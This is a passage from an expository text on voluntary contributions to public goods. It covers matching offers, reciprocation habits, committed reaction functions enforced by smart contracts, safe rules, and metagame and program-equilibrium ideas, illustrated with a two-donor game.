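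Of the 50 participants in pairs with several equilibria, 36 per cent chose the contribution that belonged to the equilibrium with the highest joint payoff. A further 26 per cent chose the equilibrium with the lowest total or one in the middle, and 36 per cent chose an amount that belonged to no equilibrium. Among the 16 people who best met the theory's assumptions, 44 per cent chose the equilibrium with the highest joint payoff and 38 per cent chose the lowest or the middle one. The samples are small, but the results suggest that people who would all like to cooperate may still fail to because they disagree about which equilibrium to aim for.

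### Why contributions fall

When groups play the linear game for several rounds, contributions usually start fairly high and end near zero. Wolff suggests that disagreement over the equilibrium starts the decline. People who expected more than they got then lower their contributions, and others respond by lowering theirs.

Ambrus and Pathak (2010), in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, explain the decline without any disagreement among players. In their model, some players care only about money, and others have a target contribution that rises with what the rest give now and gave in the past. Selfish players contribute early because this makes the reciprocal players give more in later rounds. As the end approaches, fewer rounds remain in which to benefit, so selfish players stop contributing and reciprocal players give less in response.

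Ambrus and Pathak rule out multiple equilibria by assuming that some players are selfish and that one more unit from everyone else never raises a reciprocal player's target by more than one unit. This leaves a single equilibrium path, for the same reason that a matcher and a half-matcher are in equilibrium only when both contribute zero.

Their experiments with ten-round games support parts of this account. In groups that had already played together once, each extra unit in the others' average first-round contribution raised a player's second-round contribution by 0.73 units. On average, players who had behaved selfishly in an earlier game stopped contributing between rounds five and six, and reciprocal players between rounds seven and eight. Before starting again with the same group, 69 per cent of participants predicted that nobody would give anything in the last round, but these participants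 gave more than half of their money in the first.

That forecast is hard to explain if contributions fall only because people are disappointed. But disagreement may still matter in some groups. In six out of ten of Wolff's three-player groups, zero is the only equilibrium, so contributions would not settle above zero. The other groups could in principle have kept giving.

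## Choosing a reaction function in advance

The people who filled in contribution schedules were reporting how they wanted to respond to others. A player might instead choose a rule for its effect on the others and commit to it before anyone gives. These rules are *committed reaction functions*. Their fixed point determines what everyone gives, and in equilibrium no player can gain by committing to a different rule. In the two-donor game, these commitments can raise gifts from 4 each to the efficient 6, but they can also support gifts below 4.

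### Offers to match

Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, proposed one of the simplest rules, an offer to match other people's gifts. Players first announce their matching rates and then choose their "flat" gifts, the amounts they give before any matching. He predicted that identical players with perfect information would reach an efficient outcome without coercion.

Suppose Ann and Beth play the two-donor game, and each has promised to match the other's flat gift one for one.

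1. If Ann's flat gift is g and Beth's is h, Ann pays g plus a match of h. Beth pays h plus a match of g. Each therefore pays s = g + h.
2. The fund holds 2s.
3. Each donor's payoff is (12 − s) × 2s, which is highest when s = 6.
4. Each pays 6, the fund holds 12, and each gets 72.

Matching works by making gifts cheaper. When Ann adds one unit to the fund, Beth's match pays for half of it. It makes no difference whether the flat gifts are 6 and 0 or 3 and 3, because each donor pays 6 in total either way.

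The matching rates must also be best responses to each other. Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006), in *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*, solve for them with payoffs that include those of the two-donor game. If Ann's rate is m and Beth's is μ, Ann can add a unit to the fund by giving directly, at a cost of 1/(1 + μ), or by getting Beth to give more and paying the match, at a cost of m/(1 + m). The second way is cheaper while mμ < 1, so each donor keeps raising her own rate until mμ = 1. With equal incomes, both rates are 1.

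If Beth's rate is 1, Ann gets 72 by choosing 1 or any lower rate, but only 45 by choosing 1.5. With a lower rate she still gets 72 because she makes the whole flat gift of 6 and Beth matches it. Ann's own offer therefore doesn't raise her payoff, and she makes it in equilibrium only because she loses nothing by doing so.

The outcome is different if only Ann can commit. She offers to match Beth's contribution at a rate of 1/2, Beth gives 6, and Ann adds 3. The fund holds 9, Ann gets 81, and Beth gets 54, less than the 64 she would have got without the offer.

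### What matching requires

Once Beth has made her flat gift, Ann would rather keep the money she promised. Guttman (1982) responds in *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action* that he has in mind people who deal with each other indefinitely, so someone who broke a promise would not be believed the next time. Boadway and colleagues are less confident, citing governments that have broken promises of foreign aid.

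Guttman also assumes that offers are linear, partly to keep the mathematics manageable and partly because he doubts that people would consider every possible formula. The players need to know one another's gifts, matching rates and demand for the good, and he admits that this information is harder to get as the group grows.

In the 1982 paper, Guttman found that matching falls short of the efficient rate if donors want more of the good as they grow richer, and that the shortfall grows with the size of the group. Boadway and colleagues found no shortfall with two such donors. The results probably differ because Guttman assumed a constant rate at which one donor's flat gift falls when another's rises. In the two-donor game, this rate rises from 1/2 when neither donor matches to 1 when both match one for one.

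Efficient matching can also leave a donor worse off. *Participation Constraints of Matching Mechanisms* (Liu, 2014) gives an example in which the donors' incomes, in the units of the two-donor game, are 9 and 12. Without matching, each donor gets a payoff of 49. With the efficient matching rates, 3/4 for the poorer donor and 4/3 for the richer one, the poorer donor gets 47.25 and the richer one gets 63, so the poorer donor would do better to stay out of the scheme.

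Liu's remedy is to start with small matching rates. If both donors already give something, there are always small rates that help both, whatever their preferences, but this is not guaranteed if one donor gives nothing. In this example, if each matches a tenth of the other's flat gift, both payoffs rise to about 50.5. Small offers also require less trust and less information.

In *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*, Guttman reports that participants' contributions rose with one another's, and he takes this as support for matching over Cournot's assumption that others' gifts are fixed. A wish to reciprocate would produce the same pattern, so the evidence does not show that the matching was strategic.

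### A promise with a threshold

Boadway and colleagues also consider a rule with a single step. Ann promises to give a certain amount if Beth first gives at least some minimum. Ann chooses the two amounts that are best for her, provided Beth does at least as well as she would by refusing. In the two-donor game, the fund always reaches the efficient total of 12, but how the gains are divided depends on what happens if Beth refuses.

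| If Beth gives too little | Beth's payoff from refusing | Gifts of Ann and Beth under the deal | Payoffs of Ann and Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gives nothing | 36 | 3 and 9 | 108 and 36 |
| Both choose gifts as in the simultaneous game | 64 | 5.33 and 6.67 | 80 and 64 |
| Ann gives her best response, and Beth adds no more | 72 | 6 and 6 | 72 and 72 |

In the first row, Beth is no better off than if she had paid for the whole fund alone. This outcome depends on Ann's threat to give nothing. If Beth gave only 6 despite the threat, Ann's best response would be to give 3, so Ann needs some way to commit to giving nothing in that case.

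### Habits of reciprocating

Ann's offers cover a single exchange, but people who deal with each other for a long time often respond out of habit. In Polevoy, de Weerdt and Jonker (2016), *The Game of Reciprocation Habits*, two people act on each other again and again, and the choice they make is how strongly to respond. What each does is a mixture of her own *kindness*, a fixed number, and what the other did last:

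x(t) = (1 − r₁)k₁ + r₁ y(t − 1)

y(t) = (1 − r₂)k₂ + r₂ x(t − 1).

Here k₁ and k₂ are the kindness of the two people, and r₁ and r₂, between 0 and 1, are the weights they put on each other's last action. Both start by acting on their kindness alone. Unless both weights are 1, x approaches

((1 − r₁)k₁ + r₁(1 − r₂)k₂) / (1 − r₁r₂),

and exchanging the subscripts gives the limit of y.

Suppose Ann's kindness is 0, Beth's is 6 and both weights are 1/2. Ann gives 0, 3, 1.5, 2.25, ... and Beth gives 6, 3, 4.5, 3.75, .... The formula gives limits of 1.5/0.75 = 2 for Ann and 3/0.75 = 4 for Beth. These limits are also the fixed point of the rules x = y/2 for Ann and y = 3 + x/2 for Beth. The players approach it as in the Cournot process, except that they follow rules of habit instead of best responses.

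Each person's payoff is what she receives in the long run minus β times what she gives, where β is the cost of giving one unit. In the table, Ann chooses her weight while Beth's stays at 1/2.

| Ann's weight | Ann gives | Beth gives | Ann's payoff if β = 1/4 | if β = 1/2 | if β = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

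Each extra unit that Ann gives brings back half a unit from Beth and costs Ann β. If β is below 1/2, Ann does best to give as much as she can by copying the kinder Beth exactly. If β is above 1/2, she does best to give as little as she can by ignoring Beth. At 1/2 she is indifferent. Polevoy and colleagues prove that the less kind person's best weight depends in general on whether the other person's weight is above or below her own cost. The comparison works the other way for the kinder person, because she gives less when she copies more. If Ann's weight is above Beth's cost, Beth does best to ignore Ann and stay kind.

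They also allow a *floating* habit, in which a person mixes the other's last action with her own last action instead of her kindness. If both people float with weights of 1/2, both end up giving 3. If only Ann floats, both end up giving 6, because Ann's giving moves towards Beth's while Beth's keeps returning towards her kindness. When giving is cheap enough for both, having only Ann float is an equilibrium in the choice between the two habits, and it maximises the sum of their payoffs.

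If they can also choose their weights, there is another, worse equilibrium in which neither floats. Each person's weight equals the other's cost, so neither can gain by changing. As the costs approach zero, so do the weights. Ann then gives 0 and Beth gives 6, and their payoffs add up to 6 instead of 12.

Polevoy and colleagues exclude weights of exactly 0 and 1 from these games because they think people rarely copy or ignore each other completely. Two people who copied each other exactly, starting from 0 and 6, would swap those numbers forever. But in the paper's analysis, the best weight is 0 or 1 in most cases. With both excluded, a person who wants to copy as much as possible has no best choice, since there is always a weight closer to 1. So when neither person floats, the only equilibria left are those in which both people are indifferent.

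### Several relationships at once

People also have to decide where to put their effort. In *Reciprocation Effort Games*, Polevoy and de Weerdt (2018) give each person a budget to divide among several groups, such as a club and a reading seminar. A person's initial effort in each group sets their kindness there, and floating habits determine their later actions. Everybody in a group ends up acting at the same level, a weighted average of the members' initial efforts.

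An extra unit of effort therefore raises the level by the same amount in every group. Anyone whose cost is below 1 should spend her whole budget, divided among the groups in any way, and anyone whose cost is above 1 should spend nothing. Polevoy and de Weerdt find it unintuitive that the division makes no difference, but this follows from their assumption that everyone takes part in every group, however little they contribute.

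A minimum effort changes this. Suppose that only people who contribute at least half as much as the largest contributor may take part, and that a person left alone gets nothing. Then nobody contributing anywhere is an equilibrium, since anyone who started would be alone. If nobody's cost is above 1, there are also equilibria in which everyone joins the same group. With budgets of 12 and 4, the richer person contributes only 8, because contributing more would exclude the poorer one.

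Polevoy and de Weerdt also consider people whose budgets are too small for all the responses their habits call for. If these people reduce their responses to fit their budgets, their actions still converge.

### Committing to a whole rule

In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, the Copenhagen economists Jens Gudmundsson and Jens Leth Hougaard let each player commit to any rule, not just a single number such as a matching rate or a weight. Players would commit through smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Each player would deposit money with a contract that states her rule and that nobody can change afterwards. Another contract would collect the rules, find a fixed point, make the payments and return any remaining money.

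The game has these parts:

- Each player has a finite number of possible actions, and her rule assigns one of them to every combination of the others' actions.
- An outcome can occur only if it is a fixed point of the rules.
- If the rules have several fixed points, each player values them by the one she likes best. If they have none, she values them at minus infinity.
- A list of rules is an equilibrium if one of its fixed points is the best for everybody, and if no player can do better by her own valuation with a different rule.

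To check the last condition, we need only consider switches to a constant rule, which prescribes the same action whatever the others do. If another rule would produce a fixed point in which Ann gives 3, then committing to give 3 regardless would produce the same fixed point.

If both donors in the two-donor game with whole-dollar gifts commit to their ordinary best responses, breaking ties in favour of 4, their reaction functions intersect at gifts of 4 each. This pair of rules is not an equilibrium in the choice of rules, because Ann can gain a first-mover advantage by committing to give nothing.

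Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove that every such game has a pure-strategy equilibrium, whatever the payoffs. They put the players in some order and let each player's rule depend only on the actions of earlier players. Each player then chooses as she would if the players moved in that order and foresaw the later responses. In Matching Pennies, for example, one player always shows heads and the other responds to it.

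The method also works for the ring of three, which has no pure-strategy equilibrium when the players choose actions. Ann always contributes, Beth contributes if and only if Ann does, and Carol contributes if and only if Ann does not. Ann and Beth contribute and get 6 each, and Carol gets 10. Ann would like to keep her own contribution and still benefit from Beth's, but if Ann stopped contributing, Beth would stop too and Ann would get nothing.

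### What rules can support

With two players, an outcome can be an equilibrium in rules exactly when each player gets at least the payoff she can guarantee herself whatever the other does. In the two-donor game, that payoff is 36, which a donor gets by giving 6 when the other gives nothing.

To support gifts of 6 each, both donors commit to giving 6 if the other gives 6 and nothing otherwise. A donor who gives any other amount gets at most 35, because the partner then gives nothing. The reasoning is familiar from repeated games, where the threat of future punishment supports cooperation. Here the players meet only once, and the rule itself sets both the reward for giving 6 and the punishment for giving any other amount.

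The same reasoning supports much worse outcomes. If each donor commits to giving 2 when the other gives 2 and nothing otherwise, both get 40, and neither can do better by changing only their own commitment. Gifts of 10 each can be supported in the same way and also pay 40. Of the 169 pairs of whole-dollar gifts from 0 to 12, 81 meet the condition, including the 3 and 9 that Ann could obtain with her threshold promise.

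With at least four players, or with three who have at least three actions each, every outcome is an equilibrium outcome, even one that everybody dislikes. For example, suppose players 0, 1 and 2 each choose 0, 1 or 2, and we want everyone choosing 0 to be an equilibrium outcome. Each player's rule is to choose 0 if both others do. Otherwise, player i chooses the action that makes the total leave a remainder of i when divided by 3. A total has only one remainder, so at any other outcome at least two players are violating their rules, and a player who changes only her own rule cannot create a new fixed point.

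### When the rules have several fixed points or none

Gudmundsson and Hougaard have players judge a list of rules by the fixed point they each like best. Suppose Ann and Beth both commit to matching the other's gift up to 6. Every common gift from 0 to 6 is a fixed point, and both like 6 best, so this counts as an equilibrium in which each gets 72. But if the coordinating program began at zero and raised gifts only when the rules required it, it would stop at zero. The donors would still have to make sure that it picked the highest fixed point. That is easier to agree on than the gifts themselves, because both donors prefer the highest fixed point.

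The result depends on this optimism. If Ann expected the worst fixed point instead, she would rather commit to giving 6 unconditionally, which makes Beth's rule produce 6. But Beth's best reply to a certain 6 is to give 3, so neither player would keep matching.

Players may also disagree about which fixed point is best. In the threshold game, where two players must raise 10 for something worth 6 to each, suppose both commit to paying whatever is missing, up to 6. Ann prefers the fixed point where she pays 4 and Beth pays 6, while Beth prefers the reverse. The definition of equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring a single fixed point that every player likes best.

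The other assumption is that having no fixed point is worse than any other outcome. Gudmundsson and Hougaard describe this as a convention, since the model does not specify what happens then. A natural possibility is that all players get their deposits back. Each player would then get 0 in the two-donor game and her income of 12 in the two-player linear game. A player can guarantee herself at least that much in either game, so the two-player result still holds in both.

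The result for larger groups is less robust. In the construction with remainders, any player can eliminate the only fixed point by committing to a different action. If she got her money back, she would do so whenever the intended outcome gave her less than a refund. So with refunds, this construction supports only outcomes that everybody likes at least as well as giving nothing. The existence theorem does not need the convention for cases with no fixed point. Games in which every rule rises with the others' contributions don't need it either, because Tarski's theorem then guarantees a fixed point.

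### Safe rules

Many of these equilibria depend on threats that would hurt the person who made them. If Ann has promised to give nothing unless Beth gives 6, and Beth gives 2, Ann gets 24, although she could have guaranteed herself 36. Gudmundsson and Hougaard call a rule *safe* if, whatever the others do, the player's response gives her at least the payoff she could have guaranteed herself.

In the two-donor game, safe rules allow only one equilibrium outcome, in which each donor gives 6. Against a partner who gives nothing, the only gift that yields 36 is 6, so every safe rule prescribes 6 in that case. Either donor can therefore get 72 by committing to give nothing, so each must get at least 72 in equilibrium. The payoffs can add up to at most 144, so each donor gets exactly 72, which happens only if both give 6. One rule that produces this outcome is to give 6 if the other gives 6, and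 otherwise to give one's ordinary best response, rounded down to a whole dollar.

This works only because the two demands can just be met together. Gudmundsson and Hougaard give an example in which each player can get 3 by choosing aggressively, because a safe opponent has to give way, but no outcome gives both players 3. That game therefore has no equilibrium in safe rules. They prove that a safe equilibrium exists whenever the players' most cautious actions form an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and that if any safe equilibrium exists, an efficient one does too.

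### Which rule to choose

Gudmundsson and Hougaard study games in which everybody invests in a common project. They look for a rule that a player could adopt without knowing what the others will choose, and consider only rules under which the player never invests less when others invest more. If the others all follow one rule, whatever it is, the player's rule must do at least as well as adopting theirs. It must also respond in the same way to any two situations that offer the player the same payoffs.

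Under the first requirement, the player must match the others if they all invest the same amount, and otherwise invest an amount between their lowest and highest. The second requirement depends on the game. In a weakest-link game, only the lowest of the others' investments affects her payoff, so she must match that minimum. In the linear public-good game, only their total matters, so she must match their average, rounded up or down to a whole number.

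Rounding down is better. For example, in the laboratory game with four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, each player gets 32 if all four give 20. Suppose one player instead commits to giving 18.

- If the others round up, they see an average of 19⅓ and go on giving 20. The player who gives 18 gets 2 + 0.4 × 78 = 33.2, so undercutting pays.
- If the others round down, they drop to 19 and then to 18. Everybody gets 2 + 0.4 × 72 = 30.8, so it doesn't.

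If one player gives nothing and the others round down, the others' contributions fall step by step to zero. Kim's contract to pay only if the other three farmers pay is the same rule for yes-or-no contributions. If all four farmers sign such a contract, everybody paying is a fixed point.

Rounding down is not always the best choice, since a player whose partners give unconditionally would earn more by keeping her money. Gudmundsson and Hougaard show that rounding down can maximise the group's total payoff among safe rules, but this holds only if the return on each token is barely above the level at which giving becomes worthwhile for the group. With four players and 20 tokens, the return would have to lie between 0.25 and about 0.253.

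A similar result singles out matching the minimum in weakest-link games, where it is at least as good as any other rule if no other player's rule lowers their investment when others invest more. The result holds only when investment is risky compared with its benefits. In a well-known experiment in which participants failed to coordinate, each unit of the group's lowest investment was worth 2 to every player, and this value would have had to be below 1.2 for the result to apply.

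They also simulated the laboratory game with a pool of 500 rules that all initially prescribed giving nothing. Random groups of four rules played each other, and altered copies of the most successful rules replaced the least successful ones. After 15 billion games in 100 separate runs, the typical surviving rule was very close to the average rounded down when the others gave a lot. The rules were less regular at low contributions, which rarely occurred by then. The simulation calculated payoffs from the highest fixed point in every game, so it does not test whether such rules would succeed without that assumption.

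### From metagames to programs

The idea of choosing a rule of response goes back to John von Neumann, and Nigel Howard developed it in the 1960s and 1970s as the theory of *metagames*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose Beth's strategy is a rule that responds to Ann's action, and Ann's strategy is a rule that responds to Beth's rule. If Beth copies Ann, and Ann cooperates if and only if Beth's rule is to copy, both cooperate. This is an equilibrium because Beth would defect if Ann did, and Ann would defect if Beth chose any other rule.

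Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, objected that metagame theory does not solve the paradox that both players do better by acting irrationally. Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, offered his solution as a description of behaviour, not advice. Robinson's objection holds for players who cannot commit, because defecting still gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A contract that carries out the players' rules changes the game so that cooperation can be each player's best choice.

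Moshe Tennenholtz's *program equilibrium* (2004) replaces the rules with computer programs that can read each other. One of his programs cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. In 2010, Adam Kalai and three co-authors studied commitments that can similarly depend on one another. Both they and Tennenholtz obtained a two-player result that resembles the one for committed reaction functions.

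When players choose programs that respond to each other's programs, they have infinitely many choices, even when each player has only two actions. Gudmundsson and Hougaard's rules respond only to actions, so each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has four rules to choose from. Their rules also depend less on exact wording. Tennenholtz's program would defect against one that always cooperates because the two programs' texts differ, while a player committed to copying the other's action would cooperate.
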